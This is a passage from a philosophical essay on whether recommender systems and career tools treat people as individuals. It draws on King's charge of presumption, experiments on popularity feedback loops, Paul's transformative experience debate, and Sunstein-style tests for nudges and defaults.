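He also admits that his claim is hard to test. If people accept any option that fits a general aim, their acceptance can't reveal how specific the aim was.

### Sara and the swimming pool

The other part of the explanation concerns evidence. King calls attributing an aim to someone presumptuous if and only if the main evidence for it is that the person has some characteristic and most people with that characteristic have that aim.

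King's example is Sara, an American woman in her late twenties with a slightly above-average income for her age. In the past two days she has bought a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. Suppose the vast majority of several thousand people with the same characteristics plan to visit an outdoor pool within two weeks. Anyone who concludes from this alone that Sara plans to go takes what King calls the statistical stance. The inference would work equally well if the data listed her characteristics only as numbers 1 to 8, because it doesn't depend on what her purchases are for.

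Alternatively, we can try to understand what Sara is doing. Swimsuits are for swimming, and towels are for drying off afterwards. The sunglasses suggest that she will be outside, perhaps at a beach, a lake or an outdoor pool, and only a pool explains the shampoo. This resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what someone will do by treating her as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

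Both ways of thinking lead to the same answer, and King accepts that the statistical one may be safer, since the sunglasses could be a gift. He also accepts generalising about people's bodies, as clinical trials do, but he objects to using generalisations to infer what a person wants or thinks, because this treats her as an instance of a pattern without considering her reasons.

By this definition, collaborative filtering is always presumptuous, because it assumes that people who have agreed before will agree again. A system that recommends films only because they resemble ones the viewer already likes doesn't make this assumption, so it isn't presumptuous. King still thinks recommenders meet real needs, especially when people face a bewildering number of options. The two reservations he weighs against these benefits are that automation spreads a fault that is fairly minor between acquaintances,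 and that it may push people towards conformity.

### Every inference generalises

An obvious reply is that all prediction relies on generalisation. Celina's parents assumed that she would keep liking what she had liked before, and nobody could work out Sara's plans without knowing what people generally do with swimsuits. King agrees that there is no sharp boundary between statistical and individual evidence, but he answers that whether a guess is ethical doesn't depend only on how reliable it is. That seems right, but he still needs to explain what treating someone as an individual involves.

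In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, of whatever kind. He says it can't mean avoiding statistics, because our evidence about people is always partly statistical. The administrator fails Lippert-Rasmussen's test because he could have written to Celina. If he had no way to reach her, he could pass it by using everything he had, including her sex if that helped him predict. The account also seems to have the odd implication that Netflix treats its members less as individuals by leaving out their age and gender, if these would improve its predictions.

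Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that a decision-maker has to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her life through her choices, and must not disparage her ability to choose for herself. The administrator learns nothing from Celina's sex about how she has lived. A film service that compares viewers' ratings does better by this standard than one that compares their ages, because ratings at least reflect something the viewer did, although King's definition counts both services as presumptuous.

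Eidelson's account seems to fit our reactions best. It explains why a guess based on Celina's photograph is worse than one based on her previous jobs, even if both come from a table of other people's choices. In practice, though, all three accounts give reason to object to a career tool that names an occupation based on a newcomer's age and degree when it could have asked her what she liked about biology.

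### A prediction of conformity

King's worry about conformity draws on Mill, who devoted a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) to individuality. Mill thought people should take customs into account as evidence of what others have learned from experience, but he gave three reasons not simply to follow them. First, other people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, what they learned may be right for most people but not for a particular person. Third, even when a custom suits someone, following it merely because it is the custom doesn't develop her own judgement.

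Better data could answer Mill's first two reasons but not the last. The last gives people a reason to weigh the suggestions they receive, but it doesn't show that nobody should make suggestions.

King predicts that people will often accept an assistant's suggestions without much thought, and that their aims will then come to match other people's. For example, suppose that of every 100 biology graduates, 40 firmly want laboratory work, 30 firmly want to teach, and 30 would be happy with either. Last year the flexible graduates split evenly, so 55 went into laboratories and 45 into teaching. A tool that recommends the more common choice now suggests laboratory work to everyone. The flexible graduates accept, 70 go into laboratories, and next year's data support the recommendation even more strongly. But if 25 of the 30 flexible graduates had happened to choose teaching last year, the tool would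 have recommended teaching, and 60 would have become teachers. The same preferences can therefore produce data that favour either career, and none of the flexible graduates would complain.

### Eight versions of the charts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, tested whether popularity can build on itself like this. The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, to watch the same market develop eight times.

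They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who saw the counts also saw the songs in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The table gives the results as reported in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. The gap is the average difference in a song's market share between one group of participants and another.

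| | Inequality | Gap between groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid with counts | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| List, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| List ordered by counts | 0.51 | 1.3 |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 points is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The ordered list had the strongest effect, though some of this comes from position alone. Krumme and colleagues found that people were more likely to try songs near the top even when the order was random.

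A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), reversed the songs' true popularity and showed the false figures to new participants. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so the misleading figures seem to have left them with less music they liked.

These results don't show that people came to like the same things. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data and concluded that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Some of their evidence is indirect and comes from simulated listeners, whose chance of downloading a song they had heard depended only on the song. The simulation came close to the real results, with an inequality of 0.52 for the ordered list. If they are right, the participants' behaviour converged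 more than their tastes did.

People may also push back against the crowd. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 online comments. Comments given an initial fake upvote went on to attract more upvotes. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes, and had no clear effect overall. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that a better option could recover from a bad start if enough people resist the crowd and choose it, because their choices give others a reason to choose it too.

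### When a recommender learns from its own advice

A recommender can create a similar loop without showing anyone a download count, because it learns from choices it has already influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Similar people should choose some of the same things anyway, so the study measured how much more users' choices overlapped than they would have with ideal recommendations.

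When a system learned from users' choices only once, the extra overlap was small and soon disappeared. When it kept learning from choices it had influenced, the overlap kept growing without a corresponding gain for users. This happened with every method except random recommendation. Matching users to the attributes of items they liked, which King does not consider presumptuous, increased the similarity between users the least, but still more than was ideal. The users whom the systems served worst also tended to be those whose behaviour moved closest to their neighbours', which adds to the problems of people with unusual tastes.

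More realistic simulations give mixed results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase records and found that recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total sales on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by the same group, extended this work to music and compared eight recommenders over two simulated years. On the Amazon data, three of the eight more than doubled the overlap between users when they followed every recommendation instead of none. On data from the music service Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender made listeners slightly less alike.

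The later paper also reports that each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time. This happened at a similar rate however often users followed recommendations, so recommendations may not be the main cause. When users chose for themselves, 40% of the options they considered were generally popular items and another 40% were their own past favourites, so the model's design may have caused some of the narrowing.

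Experiments on real services have also had conflicting results. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2019) found that collaborative filtering at a large North American retailer concentrated sales on fewer products, although individual customers explored more. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) found the opposite pattern on Spotify. They gave some users podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to, and others the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. The personalised recommendations made each person's listening about 12% less varied, but listening across all users about 6% more varied. In the 2025 Netflix experiment, a better recommender also moved viewing away from the biggest hits.

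King's prediction therefore seems too general. Whether recommendations make people more alike depends on what they would have seen otherwise, and a system with a lot of data about its users can steer them toward different choices. The prediction is most plausible for new users, because a service that has only their age or degree must give many of them the same suggestions.

His point about missing error signals has better support. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Among users who got the promotion, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use rose by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

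Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it had collected little evidence of its mistake. The campaign accidentally supplied that evidence, and the system then kept recommending similar videos. These users apparently wanted something they were not getting, whereas those in King's case would have been equally happy with several options. The new videos may also just have been harder to stop watching, which would work against a campaign about sleep.

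### What past choices are still worth

A service has a thousand pieces of evidence about an option if a thousand people choose it independently, but fewer if they choose it from a list that the service ordered. In that case, the service may be mistaking its own earlier guesses for other people's opinions.

*Do recommender systems benefit users?* (Yeung, 2018) models users who each have one taste and sometimes pick a product that matches it, but otherwise buy whatever the system recommends. If they rely on recommendations too often, the recommendations become no better than random. In one version with ten tastes, users had to choose for themselves about 73% of the time before the recommendations became fully accurate. Below such thresholds, the system could still score highly on the standard test of predicting purchases hidden from it, because users had bought what it recommended. With real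 film data, accuracy changed more gradually, but the standard test still overstated it.

Users who try to steer a recommender distort the record too. In *On Recommendation Algorithms and What Makes Us Boring*, Raicu quotes a *Wired* columnist who suggests that people hesitate before watching an unusual film in case it affects their future recommendations.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Yeung improved his system by giving extra weight to products people had chosen for themselves. Chaney and colleagues advise services to record both what they recommend and what people choose, so that researchers can separate the two. A service can also compare how many people tried an option with how many liked it. Suppose 400 people try one song and 100 download it, while 50 try another and 25 download it. The first has four times as many downloads, but people who tried the second were twice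 as likely to download it. This correction is imperfect, because those 50 may have had unusual tastes.

Choices of occupation are harder to correct in this way. Few people try several careers, and those who do can't easily say how much their parents, teachers or a chatbot influenced the first one. If chatbots steer many of this year's biology graduates, those graduates' careers will be weaker evidence of what would suit the next group.

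### Recognising oneself in a group

Comparison with others can also help a person become more authentic. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) considers two parts of authenticity: acting on desires one endorses on reflection, and understanding oneself. He thinks current recommenders often hinder the first because they rely on clicks and viewing times, which are poor evidence of what people want on reflection.

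But recommenders can help with self-understanding. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. By King's definition the recommendations were probably presumptuous, yet they led House to a more accurate view of herself.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who accept an algorithm's verdict about their minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that House did not simply accept a verdict, because the recommendations prompted her to ask a question that she then answered herself.

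People like House would benefit from knowing why they see what they see. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who considers herself progressive but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives. But the service may have chosen the posts only because of the London neighbourhood where she lives. An explanation that mentioned "users like you" would not have helped her, because she still would not know whether those users behaved like her or lived near her.

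Brown therefore wants recommenders that people can understand and control, although he sees a tension between the two aims. If House had chosen everything in advance, she might never have seen the recommendations that made her think. He proposes that the service name the group it has matched someone with and ask whether she wants more of what that group likes. This could also supply King's missing error signal, since she could say that the comparison was wrong. But Brown has little evidence for these benefits. House is a real case, but Farah is invented, and nobody knows how many people recommendations help or mislead in this way.

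### Friends and strangers

Another reply to King is that friends generalise about us too. Celina relied on friends who had enjoyed the sales job, and nobody objects to that, because she decided how well their enjoyment predicted her own. King counts advice from people who know us well among our most valuable resources, even when it is more specific than anything we had in mind, though he warns that friends can settle our aims too early.

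It would be presumptuous for a stranger to tell the career newcomer that women with biology degrees usually like teaching, but she could laugh it off, and he would say it to only a few people. A chatbot could give the same advice to many thousands of graduates, who might take it more seriously. So the comparison with friends works best for systems that learn about the individual or let her draw the inference herself.

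Finally, a service may have no better evidence than what similar people want. King accepts that presumptuous guesses may be necessary when someone has to guess and has nothing else to go on. The film newcomer's first screen is such a case. She also sees many titles at once, and King notes that a list can reflect a general aim better than a single option does, so his objection has little force there.

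The objection is stronger in the case of the career newcomer, because the tool can ask her questions and doesn't have to name an occupation straight away. It could also tell her what other biology graduates went on to do and how they fared, and let her judge how much she resembles them.

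## Choices that change the person who makes them

Other graduates' experience helps a newcomer choose a career only if she would judge it as they do. Suppose she is considering medical school, and nearly every doctor she asks is glad to have gone. Years of training may have changed what those doctors care about, so that responsibility now matters more to them and free evenings matter less. If so, they are judging medicine by values she doesn't have yet and may not want.

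L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person values as well as what she knows. Parenthood and medical training might well do this. A film rarely does, and a recommender that slowly shifts someone's taste in films has a much smaller effect.

### Paul's argument about parenthood

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from the usual advice to people deciding whether to have a child. They should imagine life as a parent, compare it with life without children, and choose the one that seems better. Decision theory has a formal version of this. For each option, the person lists the possible outcomes, judges how likely each one is (*p*) and how good it would be (*v*), and calculates

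expected value = p<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …

She then takes the option with the highest total. Rough figures are good enough.

Paul argues that a childless person can't supply even rough values. She compares such a person to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether it would delight or terrify her. Similarly, in Paul's view, looking after a niece teaches a childless woman how to change a nappy, but not how she would feel about a child of her own. Paul concludes that if the woman decides by imagining how she would feel, her decision isn't rational, whether or not she chooses to have a child.

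A person who doesn't know the probabilities can still follow a rule for choosing, such as the cautious rule of taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But Paul points out that such rules still require a value for each outcome, which a prospective parent could guess correctly only by luck.

One consequence of Paul's argument is hard to accept. Suppose someone wants a child because of what she thinks parenthood would be like, and is deeply sad that she can't have one. Paul concludes that her sadness isn't rational, without calling it wrong or blameworthy.

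Paul applies the argument mainly to first children. In an online discussion, *Transformative experiences* (2015), she agrees that the case is less clear for a second or third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* extends the idea to adopted children and pets.

Paul also considers whether a prospective parent could ignore her imagination and look at how other people fared. Paul calls parents "lucky" if they are better off than they would have been without children, and "unlucky" if they are worse off. Parenthood would be the better bet if lucky parents greatly outnumbered unlucky ones and most childless people would have been better off with children. The surveys Paul cites don't support this. On many measures, parents with children at home were less satisfied with life on average than other people, although the results were mixed.

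Paul would have doubts even if the data were perfect. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she decides not to have one solely because the statistics favour childlessness. Anne has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, but in a world where the statistics favour parenthood, she has a child because of them. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because each woman treats her own feelings as irrelevant.

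### Estimating the value of an unknown experience

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it would be like. Most of us don't know what extreme torture is like, but we know enough to avoid it. They imagine a fairground attraction, the Mystery Closet, that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have gone in, and all of them greatly valued the experience. A new visitor has no idea what will happen inside, but she has an excellent reason to go in.

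Reports are usually more mixed. Suppose half of the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. A person who has never tasted it should give each reaction a 50% chance. If liking it has a value of 2 for her and nausea has a value of −1, the expected value of trying it is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she should try it unless she dislikes risk. Paul objects that a word such as "delicious" doesn't convey how intense the experience would be. But reports can include some of this information, such as how much people would pay to avoid a second helping.

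People can get evidence from observation as well as testimony. Dougherty and his co-authors point out that anyone can see that a dog bounding along a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. Someone who hates soy sauce and anchovies should be wary of Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, and a kindergarten teacher who loves being with children has some evidence about how he would find parenthood.

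They also argue that Paul's reasoning would rule out far too many rational choices. A first date might lead to parenthood, so by that reasoning a person who could not assign a value to parenthood could not rationally decide whether to accept the date.

They do not find Anne's decision bizarre. She has learned that her expectations were probably wrong, and her feelings still matter because the evidence is about whether parenthood would satisfy them. This is a good reply if the evidence comes from people who once felt as Anne does. If most of the parents surveyed had always wanted children, their happiness is much weaker evidence about her.

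Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is so hard to imagine. She has a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she had a child herself, loving it felt much as she had expected. She accepts that a prospective mother can't know whether she will have an easy baby or postnatal depression, but the woman can find out a good deal about both, and decision theory is meant to handle uncertainty about outcomes.

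Harman then imagines Cecile, who can't picture parenthood at all. A trusted adviser tells her that most people find it worthwhile, and that the vast majority of people with her personality and in her situation have richer lives as a result. Harman thinks Cecile could rationally decide to have a child based on this advice. The adviser infers from similar people, as a recommender does, but predicts how Cecile's life would go rather than what she wants. King's charge of presumption therefore has less force here, and Cecile can still say no. It is less clear whether anyone has such evidence. In 2015, Paul thought that research on which traits predict a better life as a parent had barely begun.

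*Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli that found people were no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. This finding challenges Paul's view, but it is only modestly reassuring, because people often predict their feelings about familiar outcomes badly. The meta-analysis also does not address whose feelings should count. Someone might correctly predict that she would love being a doctor and still not want to become a person who loves it.

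Paul's solution, as Villiger describes it, is to choose based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. Critics reply that if the unknown value of the experience could outweigh everything else, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. The solution also doesn't help when both options are transformative. If teaching and medicine would each change the career newcomer, she would discover something either way.

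### The vampire trial

Testimony is a good way to learn what an experience is worth to the people who have it, but it is less clear that it helps when the experience changes their values. Paul and Healy illustrate this difficulty in *Transformative Treatments* with an imaginary experiment. Psychologists ask a group of undergraduates how they feel about becoming vampires, and only a small minority like the idea. A vampire then bites a random half of them. Some time later, all the bitten students report richer lives, strongly favour being vampires and do not want to go back. The other students feel as they did before.

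The students may always have had a hidden preference for vampire life that the bite revealed, or the bite may have replaced their human preferences with a vampire's. Paul and Healy's readers know that the bite replaced the students' preferences because they know what vampire bites do, but researchers who had only the data would not know which explanation was right.

Suppose 10% of the students in each group favour being a vampire at the start of the experiment, and at the end 100% of the bitten students and 10% of the others do. The experiment would then show that the bite raised support by 90 percentage points. But the figures would be the same whether the bite revealed a preference that 90% of the bitten students already had or created a new one in them.

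Randomisation can't help with this, because it makes the groups alike before the treatment. It rules out that the people who sought out a vampire already leaned that way, but not whether the treatment then draws out a preference they already had or gives them a new one. To test that directly, researchers would have to assign some students to each process, and nobody knows how to do this.

Paul and Healy also give a more realistic example, based on research into whether studying economics makes people selfish. Suppose students randomly assigned to an introductory course become more selfish, and many now think their earlier decisions were irrational. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have helped them make the choices they had always wanted to make. Researchers could measure selfishness beforehand and randomise separately among students with low, middling and high scores. They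 would learn whom the course affects most, but either explanation could still be true.

Asking the students would not settle it either. A student the course had indoctrinated might sincerely say he now sees things more clearly. Another might say, out of embarrassment about his former views, that the course had made him a new person.

Paul and Healy argue that a transformative treatment invalidates the control group, because the treated people are in effect a new population. They compare it to an experiment in which an assistant pushes the subjects out through a side door and brings in different people. Their conclusion seems too strong. The unbitten students still show how the bitten ones would have felt without the bite, so researchers can still measure its average effect on reported satisfaction. But they can't conclude from this effect that the bite was good for the students who signed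 up.

How much it matters that a choice changed someone's preferences depends on the theory of well-being. According to hedonism, a happy vampire's life is going well regardless of where her preferences came from. On a desire-based theory, it matters a great deal whether she wanted this life before she became a vampire or only came to want it afterward.

### Being glad it happened

People can also be glad of a choice that was bad for them, even when they are thinking clearly. Suppose a fourteen-year-old reasons that she should have a baby because she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks the girl's prediction is probably right but her conclusion is wrong. Yet the same reasoning looks sensible when Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film, because she will be glad of it tomorrow.

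She explains that she will be glad about the paper tomorrow because of a reason she already has. Finishing it matters more to her than the film, both tonight and tomorrow. The girl would be glad because of her love for a particular child, and she doesn't love that child yet. Once she does, she can reasonably prefer the life she has, even if she also believes that waiting would have made her life go better.

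Harman therefore rejects the principle that if a person can expect to want something later, when her preferences will be reasonable and she will be no less informed, she should want it now. A similar principle about belief is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and coming to love someone changes what it is reasonable to want but not what is true.

If the girl waits until her twenties to have a child, she will have a different child and be glad of that instead. Harman argues that she can still make the wrong choice, because a person can be glad of either choice even though one is much worse for her.

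This makes parents' testimony less reliable, as Harman acknowledges in her later paper. A parent might say that having a son made her life better when she only means that she would not wish him away. Harman proposes asking parents for their reasons. If the parent's main reason is that she would otherwise not have had this child, Cecile learns little from her. If the parent can describe what she gained, what she lost and what she might have done instead, Cecile has better reason to believe her.

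Surveys that ask people whether they are glad they chose their career have the same problem. A doctor may be glad she went to medical school because she met her husband there, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to apply. A careers service would learn more by asking about her working week, her health and her sleep. Levitt's coin-toss study partly avoids the problem because he asked people how happy they were. Harman's doubts apply more to Levitt's later finding that they were also more satisfied with their decisions.

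### When either choice passes the test

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts the cases for Sunstein and Thaler's "as judged by themselves" test according to what people wanted beforehand. The test works well for people who have a clear aim and need help with it, such as a professor who means to join her pension plan but never gets round to it. It also works well for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit. In Sunstein's quick online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some self-control problem.

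The test works less well for people who have no settled preference, or whose preference the default creates. Sunstein imagines an employee whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Either default passes the test, so the employer needs some other way to choose.

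In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same indeterminacy in transformative choices, where people might be happy whichever path they took. They suggest that welfarist criteria might resolve it by directly comparing how well people's lives go on each path, although they recognise serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable. If doctors are glad they became doctors and laboratory scientists are glad they did not, the career tool has to compare how well the two groups' lives go or leave the choice to the newcomer.

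Sunstein argues that the test is still useful because it rules out some defaults. Suppose a cafeteria puts its salads at the front, and a customer starts eating salad but dislikes it. The new layout then fails the test for her. But a service could pass the test and still choose the worse of two paths that people would come to like.

The economist Robert Sugden raises a more basic objection in a reply that Collins (2018) quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor emphasises what he would lose without it, so he agrees and is content. Sugden adds that, shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement after the doctor's advice depends on how someone presented the options, just as his earlier one did, so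 it can't show which presentation was right.

Thaler and Sunstein could appeal to what Thomas would want if he were fully informed and free of bias. Sugden calls this a latent preference and argues that psychology gives us no reason to think that people have such preferences. Sunstein thinks it is often reasonable to assume that people have prior preferences which bias or ignorance stops them from satisfying.

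Each view seems to fit some people better than others. Goldin and Reck's consistent choosers gave some evidence of a preference that doesn't depend on how the firm presents the choice. Employees whose choices depended on the default gave no such evidence, and some of them may have had no such preference, so Sugden's objection is strongest where a default changes the most choices.

### Counting past and future selves

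An obvious repair is to apply the test twice, asking people to judge both before and after the choice. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this isn't enough. He gives two examples of a person deciding whether to adopt a child, with numbers for how much they value each life:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
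| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Anyone who doesn't adopt keeps their original values. The unhappy parent prefers adoption both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards it passes the double test. But this person would end up with a life they value at 12 instead of one they would have valued at 120.

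Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group on whose behalf the present self decides. If *w* is the weight of the later self, then

value of a life = (1 − w) × value before + w × value after

Suppose the present self gives itself three times as much weight as the later one, so that *w* is 1/4. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128, or 38, against 12 for staying child-free. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12, or 99, against 120 for staying child-free. Pettigrew would repeat the calculation with the weights the later self would choose, and allow a nudge only if the nudged option scored higher both times. With these numbers, the government may nudge the happy parent to adopt but not the unhappy one.

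The 4 and the 8 in the child-free column don't count, because they are opinions of child-free life that a person would hold only after becoming a parent.

The happy parent's numbers are so extreme that almost any weight gives the same answer. Adoption wins as long as the later self counts for more than one part in thirty. If this parent would come to value the new life at 20 instead of 128, the weights decide the matter:

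| Weight of the later self | Adopting, if later worth 128 | Adopting, if later worth 20 | Staying child-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 38 | 11 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 68 | 14 | 12 |

Pettigrew sets some limits on the weights. A person should give every self some weight, unless she finds its values morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences. Within these limits, she may favour the selves she identifies with.

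An outsider applying the test would have to find out her weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what she says, what she has chosen before, and how other people treat their own future selves. A service that relied on other people's weights would again be inferring from similar people, with much less data than it has about films. Some people have never settled on any weights, even for ordinary decisions. Whether an employee should raise her pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month depends partly on how much her retired self counts, and she may never have thought about that question.

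Choices also can't show which scale is right for these values. A happy parent who values the two lives at 128 and 4 makes the same choices as one who values them at 12.8 and 0.4. The scale matters because if the first figure is 12.8 and *w* is 1/4, adopting scores only 9.2 and staying child-free scores higher. Satisfaction surveys would help only if people meant the same thing by "very satisfied" before and after becoming parents.

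Pettigrew's answer for the happy parent is also surprising, because his own test approves of nudging a reluctant person into adopting, which is what he objected to in the original test. He can reply that this person's present values are only part of what should guide the decision. The person might reasonably answer that the government has no business acting for someone who doesn't exist yet.

### Contentment with too little

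Contentment can also mislead when people have adjusted to a lack of options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive if someone stops wanting a thing because she can't have it, without realising that this is why. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

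Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and inequality. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Women there earned less than men and had no prospect of promotion, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. She might have reported no complaints in a job satisfaction survey, and a recommender trained on such surveys would recommend the same work to other poor women. Nussbaum proposes judging people's lives instead by whether they have certain central capabilities, such as being healthy and having some control over their surroundings.

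Reports of contentment are therefore more persuasive when they come from people who knew the alternatives and could have taken them. A newcomer to medicine has more reason to trust such a report from a doctor who could easily have left the profession than from one who has to keep practising to pay off her debts. Paul and Healy make a similar point about surveys taken after any major change, since respondents may have reconciled themselves to their new state or be avoiding regret.

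However, the idea is easy to misuse. An outsider could dismiss the happiness of Walsh and Ayton's dialysis patients as adaptation, but the patients may have learned that life on dialysis can be good. Mill's treatment of judges who disagreed with him carried the same risk. The dispute is especially sharp over deafness. Harman argues that deaf adults can reasonably be glad that nobody cured them as babies, but that their gladness doesn't show that staying deaf was at least as good for them as a cure would have been. She also believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Many deaf people reject that belief, and her argument about gladness doesn't depend on it.

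So neither contentment nor an outsider's disapproval is enough on its own. The best test is probably to give people a real alternative and see whether they take it. If Jayamma had taken a better-paid job as soon as she could and been glad of it, her earlier acceptance would look like adaptation. Even this test is imperfect, because the new job might have changed her values too.

### Measuring values as well as satisfaction

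A survey that asks doctors once, in mid-career, how satisfied they are can't show whether they are satisfied because the career was good for them or because what they want has changed. A better study would ask people what they value before they choose a career and again years later. It would include both people who became doctors and people who didn't, because values also change with age. If a medical school filled some of its places by lottery, researchers could compare applicants who won with those who lost and went into something else.

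Suppose such a study rated only free time and meaningful work, each from 0 to 10. Applicants give free time 60% of the weight. By mid-career, the doctors give it 20%, while those who went into laboratories still give it 60%.

| | Free time | Meaningful work | Score by applicants' values | Score by doctors' later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Laboratory work | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

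Both groups would say they had chosen well. Medicine would score higher on an ordinary satisfaction survey, by 7.8 to 7.2, but the laboratory is better by the applicants' own values. The tool could tell the career newcomer that which career is better for her depends on how much she values her free time, and that people who go into medicine tend to value it less over time, a change she might welcome or dread.

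If one career scored higher by both sets of values, it would matter much less which set should count. Researchers would still need to check how high each score is, as well as which career ranks higher, because the unhappy parent also prefers the same life before and after.

Other data could help indicate whether medicine reveals values or replaces them. For example, researchers could have some applicants shadow a doctor for a month. If their values shifted nearly as far in that month as other people's do in ten years of practice, better information would be a more likely explanation than a gradual change of character. Researchers could also follow people who left medicine to see whether their old priorities returned. Paul and Healy are right that such results would not prove either explanation, since a month on a ward might change someone deeply, and a new value might outlast the job that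 created it.

To test Sugden's objection, researchers could also ask some doctors to list the costs of their career before judging it, and others to list the benefits first. If this alone changed their judgment, a single question about satisfaction would not be a safe basis for advice.

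## When a default is justified without asking

Even with perfect studies of doctors and laboratory scientists to inform its beliefs about the career newcomer, a service would still have to decide whether to steer her towards one career or ask her something first. That decision depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. A 70% chance of being right is enough to choose someone's film for the evening without asking, but too low to choose her profession that way.

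### One default, many defaults or a question

Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compares three policies. An organisation can give everyone the same default, give each person a default that suits her, or set no default and require everyone to choose, which he calls "active choosing". He thinks the best policy depends on how much time and effort people spend on choosing and how much harm errors do.

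A single default works well when the decision is confusing, people would rather not choose, and they have similar needs. Requiring a choice works better when the decision is familiar, people want to choose, their needs differ, and whoever would set the default knows little about them. Sunstein is most enthusiastic about personalised defaults, which, if accurate, allow for people's differences without taking up their time. However, people learn less from them than from choosing.

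To pick a default, he would usually ask what most people would choose if they were well informed. He makes an exception when the minority feels more strongly than the majority. If 55% of people slightly prefer one option and 45% strongly prefer the other, the minority's option is probably the better default.

Much depends on whether the defaults are accurate. Sunstein points out that spouses order for each other in restaurants, but a spouse has years of evidence. He accepts that a computer seller may have no record from which to work out the right privacy settings for each buyer. Any service has the same problem with a new user. It can use what suits people of her age and income, which may be good enough for choosing a pension but is much less useful for choosing an occupation.

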